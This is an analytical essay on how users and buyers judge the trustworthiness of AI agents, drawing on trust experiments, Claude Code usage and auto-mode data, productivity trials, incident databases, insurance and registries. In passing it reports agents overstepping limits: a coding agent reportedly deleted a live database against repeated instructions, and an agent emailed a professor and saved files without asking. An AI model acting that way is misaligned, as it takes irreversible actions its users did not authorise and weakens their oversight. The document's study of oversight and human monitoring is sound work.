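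*The Belief Update Gate* shows that few individual reports were close to this average. After 67.3% of cases, participants did not change their stated opinion. When they did change it, they moved nearly as far as the benchmark, with an average ratio of 0.95. That ratio overstates how closely they followed the benchmark, because it leaves out every case in which they should have moved and didn't. Still, it shows that people can average half the Bayesian rate without adjusting halfway each time, just as two clerks would if one adjusted fully after every case and the other never adjusted.

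It is hard to predict who will adjust. Familiarity with AI, enjoyment of thinking, general trust in automation and self-confidence did not separately predict whose reports stayed the same throughout a task. Surprise mattered more, since people were more likely to change their opinion when the outcome was far from what they had expected. Changes were also slightly more common early in each task, occurring after 36% to 37% of the first three cases and about 29% to 33% of the later ones.

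Some people never changed their stated opinion in any of the 30 cases. Their opinions were as far from the outcomes, on average, as everyone else's, so seeing fewer surprises doesn't explain why they never changed them. By the end of a task, their estimates were about 30 points away from the assistant's accuracy, compared with 21 points for people who changed their opinion at least once.

Participants may have learned something even when their reports didn't change. Someone whose estimate drifts from 70% to 68% may leave the slider at 70, and a bored participant may not touch it. The experiment also gave participants the correct answer immediately after every case. A clerk at a real refund desk may learn that a refund was wrong only weeks later, or never, so clerks' opinions could change even more slowly.

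These opinions affect what people delegate. With self-confidence held constant, each 10-point increase in a person's rating of the assistant was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer. With that rating held constant, each 10-point increase in self-confidence was associated with about 14% lower odds.

### When people correct the system's mistakes

The clerks at the refund desk both watch the agent and correct it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) examines whether correcting an AI system changes people's opinion of it. An earlier study by the same researchers found that making corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy.

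In the first of the new experiments, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which a simulated system had tried to draw a box around every human face. The system was right on 80% of the images in each of three rounds. Half of the people only said whether each result was correct, while the other half also had to redraw the boxes. The researchers falsely told some people in each half that the system was learning from their feedback.

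Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that making corrections lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but their tests support this only weakly. The difference in perceived accuracy just missed significance, and trust did not differ significantly. The one significant result was that people who redrew the boxes had a worse impression of how the system had changed over the three rounds, and feedback type explained only about 4% of the variance in that impression. Two of the four groups also came from the earlier study, so the experiment is not a fully independent check on it.

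Perceived accuracy fell over the three rounds in every group, even though actual accuracy stayed at 80%. In the other two experiments, perceived accuracy rose, although the system was again right 80% of the time in every round. In those experiments, 144 online workers and then 94 students reviewed a system that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks, and some of them also changed the list of words it treated as most important. The round explained about 17% of the variance in perceived accuracy among the online workers and 5% among the students. Whether people gave feedback, and what kind, made no significant difference.

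The researchers suggest that redrawing a box draws attention to an obvious mistake, whereas choosing important words feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This is plausible, but no experiment changed only how subjective the task was. The face and textbook experiments also differed in the material, the number of cases and the time each case took. Still, the experiments show that people can see a trend in a system that isn't changing. So if clerks report that the refund agent has become worse since March, the retailer should check the log before concluding that they are right.

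### Carrying trust from one task to the next

In the 2026 experiment with three tasks, people carried some of their trust in the assistant from one task to the next. If someone's final rating of the assistant on one task was 10 points higher, their first rating on the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Suppose two clerks finish a few weeks of refund work with ratings of 90% and 60%, then start using the same agent to change delivery addresses. Their first ratings on the new task would be about 9 to 13 points apart.

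Part of this could reflect personality, since an optimist will rate every task highly. But the researchers randomised the order of the tasks, and the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted the first rating on the next. The effect of accuracy disappeared once the analysis included the person's final rating. This suggests that the earlier task influences later expectations through the impression it leaves.

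Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the three tasks had unrelated accuracies, but participants could not have known that. Real agents use the same model for many tasks, so good work on one is some evidence about the others, and carrying over a third of a difference may be close to right.

When people update slowly, their starting point matters for longer. Suppose the two clerks begin the address changes 9 points apart, each with an initial opinion that carries as much weight as ten cases. After ten address changes, the gap shrinks to 4.5 points if both follow the Bayesian benchmark, but only to about 6.4 points if both move half as far each time. Both clerks have seen the agent do the same work on addresses, so the remaining gap comes from what happened with refunds.

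*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found that people distinguish sharply between tasks when an agent can act on their behalf. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and rated their trust after each one on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest (3.10) when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, and this was also the task where students most wanted to approve its actions first (4.65). They did not react the same way when the agent checked which file to submit for a graded assignment, a task with higher stakes but an answer they could verify.

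This is compatible with carry-over, because the previous task accounted for less than half of a new opinion in the other experiment. The two studies also measured different things. A student may expect the agent to write a good email and still not want it to press "send". Some students regretted delegating a job even though they rated the result a success, because the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do. In the Beta model, that job would count as a success and raise trust. The study had only 20 students and used mock documents and a test email account, so it is better evidence that this reaction exists than of how common it is.

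### Repairing trust

Better performance can restore trust after a bad start. In the house-hunting experiment, trust rose significantly in the group whose adviser was wrong in the first session and right in the next two. At first, 7% of those who looked at the adviser's suggestion submitted it, and by the last task 72% did. Some of that increase only reflects people checking the suggestions and finding the later ones correct. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that trust also recovered because people forgive early mistakes if a system seems to be learning.

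An apology, an explanation or a promise is much easier to provide than better performance, but no AI system in these experiments apologised for a failure, so the experiments cannot show how much trust an apology restores. The face-marking experiment came closest to testing a promise, because the researchers told some participants that the system was learning from their corrections. On average, those participants leaned towards believing this, but their trust and their estimates of the system's accuracy did not differ significantly from those of participants who were not told it. The face-marking errors had no consequences for the participants, so people who have just suffered from a serious failure might respond differently to a promise.

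People can trust a system too much even when it explains its outputs. In the insect study, every label came with a highlighted image meant to explain it, and novices still overestimated a classifier that was wrong more than half the time. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot establish whether they caused the overtrust. An explanation of a failure is more useful if it gives people a reason to expect a different result next time. For example, when Anthropic traced its coding agent's forgetfulness to a specific bug and fixed it, users had reason to give those failures less weight.

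Users should also believe a vendor's promises less each time the agent fails again. Suppose the refund agent has been failing once in 10 cases, and the vendor says that an update has cut this to once in 100. The retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that the vendor is right. If the next ten refunds are all correct, that chance rises to about 72%. If at least one is wrong, it falls to about 13%, and the retailer should believe the vendor's next promise less than the first. A Bayesian would respond this way, but people who rarely revise their opinions may not give a vendor enough credit for a real repair or enough blame for a false one.

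Repeated failure can also stop people from looking at an adviser's suggestions. In the group whose adviser was wrong in all three sessions, the share of participants who opened its suggestion fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last. In the group that had two bad sessions and then a good one, 63% still opened the suggestion in the final session, and about 70% of them submitted it. Those who no longer opened the suggestions could not find out that they had improved.

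## What do users do as they gain experience with an agent?

Experiments on trust usually follow people for an hour or, at most, a week, but the developer of a widely used agent can see what people do over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used the coding agent Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, users had to approve each of the agent's actions by default, but they could turn on auto-approve to let it act without asking. They could also interrupt the agent while it was working.

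Experienced users let the agent run on full auto-approve more often, and they also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

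### From approving steps to monitoring

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong or the agent needs new directions.

More frequent use of auto-approve could account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve on and 1% with it off, and experience affects only how often they turn it on. As auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. In that case, experienced users would be no more vigilant than beginners using the same setting. If the real gap between the two settings is smaller, something else must also be raising the rate, such as better judgement or harder tasks.

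Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

The agent also limits its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

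The longest turns also grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that heavy users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month.

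Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have trusted the agent more, but they also had fewer failures to deal with. This decline doesn't contradict the finding that more experienced users interrupt more often, because staff interventions were measured per session over time, while interruptions were measured per turn and compared across users with different levels of experience.

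Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human nearly five hours. But an agent that fails half the time on such tasks still needs someone to check its work, so some of the overhang may be sensible caution.

### Other explanations for the same figures

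The rise in auto-approval with experience may come partly from cautious users leaving. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve, 80% never do, and nobody changes their habits. If all of the first group but only 37.5% of the second reach 750 sessions, auto-approvers make up 40% of those who remain. The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February had to average about five a day. Anthropic could estimate how much of the rise comes from people leaving by checking how users who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first 50.

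Some users may just be changing the manual approval setting that everyone began with, rather than coming to trust the agent more. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, but it also takes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign that trust builds steadily. The smooth rise is weak evidence of that, because the average would also rise smoothly if users each turned on auto-approve once, at different times, and left it on.

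The tasks users give an agent may also change as they gain experience. Approving every step is impractical when a job has hundreds, and a difficult job gives users more reasons to interrupt. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

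Finally, people may turn on auto-approve because the prompts annoy them, not because they trust the agent more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### Newer data from developers

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and many have set up Claude Code to ask less often. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

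The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users look more closely at plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often than single commands and are easier to have an opinion about.

Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans starting 14 August 2026. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A user who has never changed a setting now gives the agent a degree of freedom that beginners previously had to opt into. Data collected after this change on how often people approve actions by hand will therefore be a poor measure of their trust.

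OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's researchers rapidly increased their use of agents. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, up 62% from September. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. Researchers were relying heavily on agents that still failed at more than half of these tasks. This can make sense if failures do little harm and are easy to notice, as when code does not run. Because the agents were improving at the same time, the growth in use cannot be attributed to experience alone.

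### What users say about building trust

Usage data show what people do but not why. GitLab's *Building trust in agentic tools* (2026), based on research with 13 users of agents from companies of different sizes, reports that trust grew through many small interactions rather than one breakthrough. Users wanted the agent to ask before critical changes, make its actions reversible, show its progress and remember their preferences. Having to repeat instructions was a common frustration. GitLab also says that one serious failure can erase weeks of confidence, which fits the laboratory findings that errors affect trust more than successes do. The research had too few users and no measurements, so it cannot show how often this happens, and GitLab sells agents with the features it recommends.

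Pochampally and colleagues studied 20 computer science students who had never used the agent OpenClaw, and their experiences show what can go wrong when people first use an agent. All 20 said the riskiest part of one task was that OpenClaw emailed a professor without a confirmation step. One student had told it to send the email but still expected it to pause first. Eight were also surprised that it had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

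The researchers attribute this "delegation regret" to the lack of permission. But the students also rated the email less successful (3.70 out of 5) than the other results (at least 4.30), so its quality may explain part of their discomfort. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, too short to show whether the students would have stopped wanting a preview after 50 good emails.

### When does checking pay?

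A user who checks an agent's work less as its record improves may be making a good decision. Suppose checking a refund costs $1, a missed failure costs $100, and a check always finds the failure. If the agent fails on 5% of refunds, an unchecked refund costs $5 on average (0.05 × $100), so checking is worthwhile. If it fails on 0.5%, the average cost is $0.50, and checking costs more than it saves. The break-even failure rate is 1%.

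This calculation goes wrong when the record is out of date. Suppose the retailer stops checking because the failure rate was 0.5%, and then an update raises it to 5%. Over the next 1,000 refunds, the retailer expects to lose 500 but loses about 5,000. The retailer may not find out for a long time, because nobody is checking and the log still looks clean.

The retailer could instead check a random tenth of refunds and go back to checking all of them once it finds two failures. The table gives the expected total cost over 1,000 refunds, including checks and missed failures.

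| Policy | Failure rate stays at 0.5% | Failure rate has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 500 | 5,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Check a random tenth, then everything after two failures | about 565 | about 2,400 |

Random checks are the cheapest of these three policies if the chance that the rate has risen to 5% is between about 2% and 24%. Below that range, it is cheapest for the retailer to check nothing, and above it, to check everything.

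The calculation also assumes that people pay attention when they check. If a check finds only a fraction q of failures, it saves 100 × q × the failure rate. At a 5% failure rate and q = 0.136, it saves 0.68, which is less than the check costs. The retailer would then need a better way of checking, because the failure rate is still too high to ignore.

### Do people stop looking?

The 0.136 figure comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the experiment measured, and approving the command did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

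The decline suggests that people pay less attention as routine approvals accumulate, although testers who click quickly may also get through more requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. Testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that auto mode missed (5%) than those it caught (about 15%).

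Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose the mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

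In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges. People missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. The difference disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task. A clerk with a long queue is more like the participants who had several tasks, so an agent's steady record may make the clerk less likely to notice when it fails.

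### When developers respond to less checking

A user's decision to stop checking can also affect what developers do. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model populations of users and developers who copy successful strategies. They define trust as checking less often, which Lee and See would call reliance.

In the main example, a user and a developer interact for 10 rounds. The developer earns 4 in each round that the user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe one is 0.1. If the user never checks, an unsafe developer earns 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 per round and a safe one earns 3.5, so being unsafe is more profitable. If the user checks every round and leaves after the first bad result, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 only once, an average of 0.39 per round, which makes safety more profitable even though the penalty is small.

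Users don't have to check every round. One strategy in the model is to check until the developer has been safe for three rounds in a row, then check a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this takes an average of 3 + 7 × 0.25 = 4.75 checks instead of 10.

The outcome of the simulations depends largely on the cost of checking. When checking costs little, developers settle on safe products. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the populations cycle. Users check less once most products are safe, developers then cut corners, and users check more again. At a cost of 1, most users stop checking, developers exploit this, and adoption collapses. A penalty larger than the cost of safety can keep developers making safe products even if nobody checks.

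The model contains no data on real users, and it assumes that checks always reveal the truth. It also assumes that each developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so three good rounds are reliable evidence about the rest. A real developer could be careful while building a reputation and cut corners once its customers stop checking. Still, the model shows how each firm can save money by relying on other firms to check, although safety deteriorates if they all do this.

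### What personal experience can miss

Even people who use an agent every day can be wrong about how much it helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task.

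The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had shortened them by 20%, but it had made the tasks take 19% longer.

The researchers calculated the slowdown from times that the developers had recorded. But each developer did only about 15 tasks and never did the same one both with and without AI, so the effect was hard for them to notice. The trial measured speed rather than reliability, and a developer who misjudges the time saved may still have a good sense of which mistakes an agent makes.

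The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their projects very well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for 10 developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both uncertainty ranges include the possibility of no effect.

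The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR's experiment lost the developers most enthusiastic about AI, whereas the people who stop using Claude Code may be the most cautious, and both kinds of departure distort comparisons among those who stay.

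To avoid this problem, METR has also tried giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it cannot show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

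People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have meanwhile become much larger. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason may be that AI speeds up tasks that matter little, such as building an interactive chart the project doesn't need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

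Some Anthropic employees report even larger gains. Those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Over the past year, the benchmark scores of the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures measure different things, since one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

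Clerks at the refund desk could make the same mistake. They may remember the refunds that the agent finished in seconds and forget the hour they spent correcting a bad one. The retailer can measure how the agent affects the time refunds take by having clerks handle a random sample without it and recording the time spent on every case, including later corrections. Clerks should not choose the sample themselves, because they might leave the most tedious refunds to the agent.

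## How do people judge an agent they have not used?

The second retailer has never used the refund agent, so it has no log to check or clerks to ask about it. Everything it knows about the agent's record comes from people who decided what to measure and what to pass on. The table lists the main channels for this information.

| Channel | Who produces it | What it usually contains | What it usually omits |
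|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | Results of tests before release | Failures in customers' use |
| Usage report | Developer | How much and how people use the agent | The share of tasks it got wrong |
| Mandatory incident report | Developer or operator | Causes and effects of serious failures | Minor failures, and often exposure |
| Public incident database | Researchers and volunteers | Failures that became public | Unreported failures, and exposure |
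| Reference or rating | Customers, some chosen or paid by the vendor | Opinions | Measured failure rates |
| Certificate | Auditor | Whether a firm's controls meet a standard | How often the agent fails |
| Insurance | Insurer | The price and terms of cover | The evidence behind the price |
| Registry | Payment network or platform | The agent's identity and permissions | The quality of its work |

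### What developers disclose

A system card is a developer's report on a model or product, usually published at release. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for such cards and other public information on 30 prominent agents. Only four agents had their own card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, a buyer could at best read a card for the underlying model, which doesn't cover the tools, memory and permissions the agent's maker has added.

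The researchers looked for eight items of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. For 25 agents, they found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. More was missing for agents sold to businesses (66% of items) than for chat agents (44%). Capability scores had been published for nine agents, often without any safety results.

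A missing item means only that the researchers found nothing public. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and shared the results privately with customers. But Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, and only four sent substantive comments. The index also describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, and many have changed since.

Usage reports contain more information about how much an agent has been used than about how well it performed. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, for example, covers how long the agent works and how often users interrupt it, but not how often its finished work was wrong.

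Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks, and its developer runs ten tests of 100 tasks each. If the developer publishes only the best result, the figure will typically be about 94%. That result would be accurate, but a buyer who relied on it would expect the agent to fail about 6% of the time instead of 10%.

### Incident reports and databases

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious failures, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked them to give the authorities the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. Such a report could contain far more detail than a customer would see, but it helps a retailer that has not used the agent only if someone publishes it. A wrong refund of £15 would be much too small to report.

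Public databases collect incidents that reach the news or that people submit. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Many more incidents never enter a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages that an incident must pass first. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's scope. If half of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, only 1 in 64 would enter the database.

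An incident is likely to pass every stage if it causes sudden, dramatic harm to a vocal English-speaking consumer. If a refund agent underpays 500 customers by £3 each, the incident may not pass even the first.

Well-known companies also attract more reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It links OpenAI, which was outside its sample, to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. That count may reflect how many people use ChatGPT and how many journalists write about it as much as how often it fails.

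Databases devoted to agents have similar limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records compiled through a search of 17 kinds of source. Some describe real damage. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Other records describe attacks that researchers showed were possible but that harmed nobody.

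Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved real harm. That percentage depends mostly on who publishes. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of accidental failures or attacks in the wild, but in only 5 of the 285 records from research demonstrations or vulnerability reports. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage would fall even if agents were no safer.

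The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. A buyer can learn very little from this gap about how dangerous autonomy is, because most records about assistants came from researchers looking for weaknesses, while more than half of those about autonomous agents came from real events. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the figures became 42% and 45%, though some of the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

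Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts cannot be used to calculate failure rates or rank vendors. They also acknowledge a conflict of interest in deciding what to collect and how to classify it, because their employer sells security products for agents.

### When the longer list belongs to the safer system

Counting failures without accounting for how much each system was used can rank systems in the wrong order. Pan and colleagues used California data to look for a trend in Waymo's exits from autonomous mode. The data also cover three other companies' test cars over the same two years.

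| Company | Exits from autonomous mode | Exits per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most exits but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's cars drove only about 98,000 miles, and their rate was seven times Waymo's. The rates can also mislead, since an exit isn't a crash, and a nervous test driver may take over more often than a relaxed one.

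Even if two agents have done the same number of tasks, their incident counts may not show which is more reliable, because many failures may go unreported. Suppose each agent completes a million tasks, and a database lists 30 incidents for the first and 10 for the second. If people report between a tenth and a half of each agent's incidents, the first had between 60 and 300 and the second between 20 and 100. The ranges overlap, so the second agent may have failed more often. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes bounds of this kind, but argues that the most direct way to get proper denominators is to get audit data from the firms that deploy the systems.

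Researchers can sometimes make a rough correction without those data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* combines incident counts with estimates of use, allows for late reports, and uses Google search trends to separate a rise in risk from a rise in attention. This could help show whether a class of systems is becoming more dangerous. It is much less useful to a retailer choosing between two refund agents, because the database may not include either one.

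### Certification

Compliance certificates are far more common than published safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of their 30 agents. Common examples are SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which mainly concern how a company protects data and manages security. HubSpot's Breeze Agents have such certificates, and an outside firm tested the system's security by trying to break in, but HubSpot hasn't published the test's methods or results.

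This kind of certificate is useful evidence about the vendor. It won't help the retailer estimate how often the agent miscalculates a refund, because a company can store customers' addresses safely and still pay them the wrong amount.

### What insurers would ask for

An insurer loses money if it misjudges an agent, so it has a stronger reason than most reviewers to examine the agent's record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers request logs of tests before deployment, logs of incidents after it, procedures for reporting near misses, evidence of version control, and ideally data on how often people override the agent. It also recommends that outside experts test each system repeatedly, and notes that some standards already require technical tests every quarter.

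To set a price, the insurer would combine this evidence in a formula that can be shortened to

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the agent's design, the sector, and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once. Trout and colleagues would ideally measure exposure by use, such as the number of requests sent to the model, rather than by the customer's revenue.

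Suppose the refund agent handles 200,000 refunds a year, fails in 0.1% of them, and costs the retailer £15 per failure. The expected loss is £3,000 a year. With adjustments that multiply this by 1.5 and a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is £5,000. If a short record showed only that the failure rate is below 0.5%, an insurer that priced at that limit would charge £25,000. A longer record would then be worth up to £20,000 a year to the retailer.

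This is a proposal, not a description of the current market. Most insurers' exposure to agents currently comes from ordinary policies that were never priced for it, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI. Other buyers would also need to read a policy's terms before treating a low premium as a good sign. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, such as false statements it generates, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. A cheap policy with that exclusion would be poor evidence about the errors the retailer fears most.

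### Registries of agents

NDTV Profit's *NPCI Plans Vetting System For AI-Driven UPI Transactions* cites a September 2026 Reuters report that the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) intended to create a registry to identify, screen and verify agents that make payments. The registry would start with UPI, India's instant payment network, and might later cover cards and bills. Users could let an agent buy groceries, for example, without approving each payment.

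NPCI had planned to launch the protocol that includes the registry at a conference in Mumbai that month. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that NPCI postponed the launch while awaiting clearance from the central bank and expected to spend several months resolving concerns about user protection and liability.

Such a registry could solve one problem with second-hand records, which is that most incident databases don't measure how much an agent has been used. If an agent has a stable identity, people can add up its payments across many shops and apps. Kawale (2026), in *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*, reports that NPCI would keep logs of agents' transactions, so it would have this measure. But NPCI would not see what the agents bought, so an agent that ordered the wrong rice one time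 in twenty could still have a payment log with no errors.

Sakhuja argues in *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent* that each payment an agent makes should leave a record of what the user asked for, how the agent understood the request and why it paid. An investigator could then tell whether the user gave a bad instruction or the agent made a bad decision. Sakhuja also points out that knowing which agent acted does not settle who should bear the loss.

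Microsoft, Google and Amazon also have agent registries, according to NDTV Profit, and The New Indian Express' *AI agents move closer to UPI payments as India builds authorisation framework* reports that Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are working on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework. A verified identity protects a shop from an impostor, but a genuine agent can still be unreliable. If a registry entry does not change when the vendor replaces the model, it may attach the old model's record to what is in effect a new agent.

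### References and ratings

Vendors often offer to put buyers in touch with satisfied customers. A vendor with 50 customers can supply three happy ones whether 50% or 90% of them are happy, so a buyer learns almost nothing from their praise about which is true. If the buyer instead picks three names at random from the full list, the chance that all three are happy is about 12% when half the customers are happy and 72% when 90% are. Customers chosen by the vendor can still be useful for specific questions, such as how many clerks their firm kept on to check refunds.

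Public ratings include reviews from customers the vendor didn't choose, but the vendor may buy some reviews. If 100 genuine reviews average 3.8 stars, 60 purchased five-star reviews raise the average to 4.25. The US Federal Trade Commission has banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews since October 2024, but prospective customers still can't easily tell which reviews are real.

Software has a similar problem. Users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can mark projects they like with a star. Hao He and colleagues identified millions of suspicious stars in *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024). Stars can affect how a project is judged. The AI Agent Index, for example, counts 20,000 stars as one sign that an open-source agent has enough public interest to be included.

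Sincere ratings can also be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial would presumably have written good reviews of the tools that slowed them down.

### Why popularity is weak evidence

It's natural but sometimes mistaken to assume that 1,000 firms know something about an agent because they have all adopted it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains this mistake through information cascades, in which people sensibly follow earlier decisions and ignore their own evidence.

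Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers decide one after another whether to adopt it, and each runs a private trial that correctly identifies whether the agent is good or bad 70% of the time. They can see whether earlier buyers adopted the agent, but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a buyer goes by their own trial.

The first two buyers adopt the agent, so both must have had favourable trials. The third buyer's trial is unfavourable. The odds that the agent is good are then

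(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3

which is a 70% chance. The third buyer should therefore adopt the agent, despite a trial that went badly. The fourth buyer knows that the third would have adopted it whatever the trial showed, and so learns nothing from that decision. The fourth is in exactly the same position as the third, and so is every later buyer.

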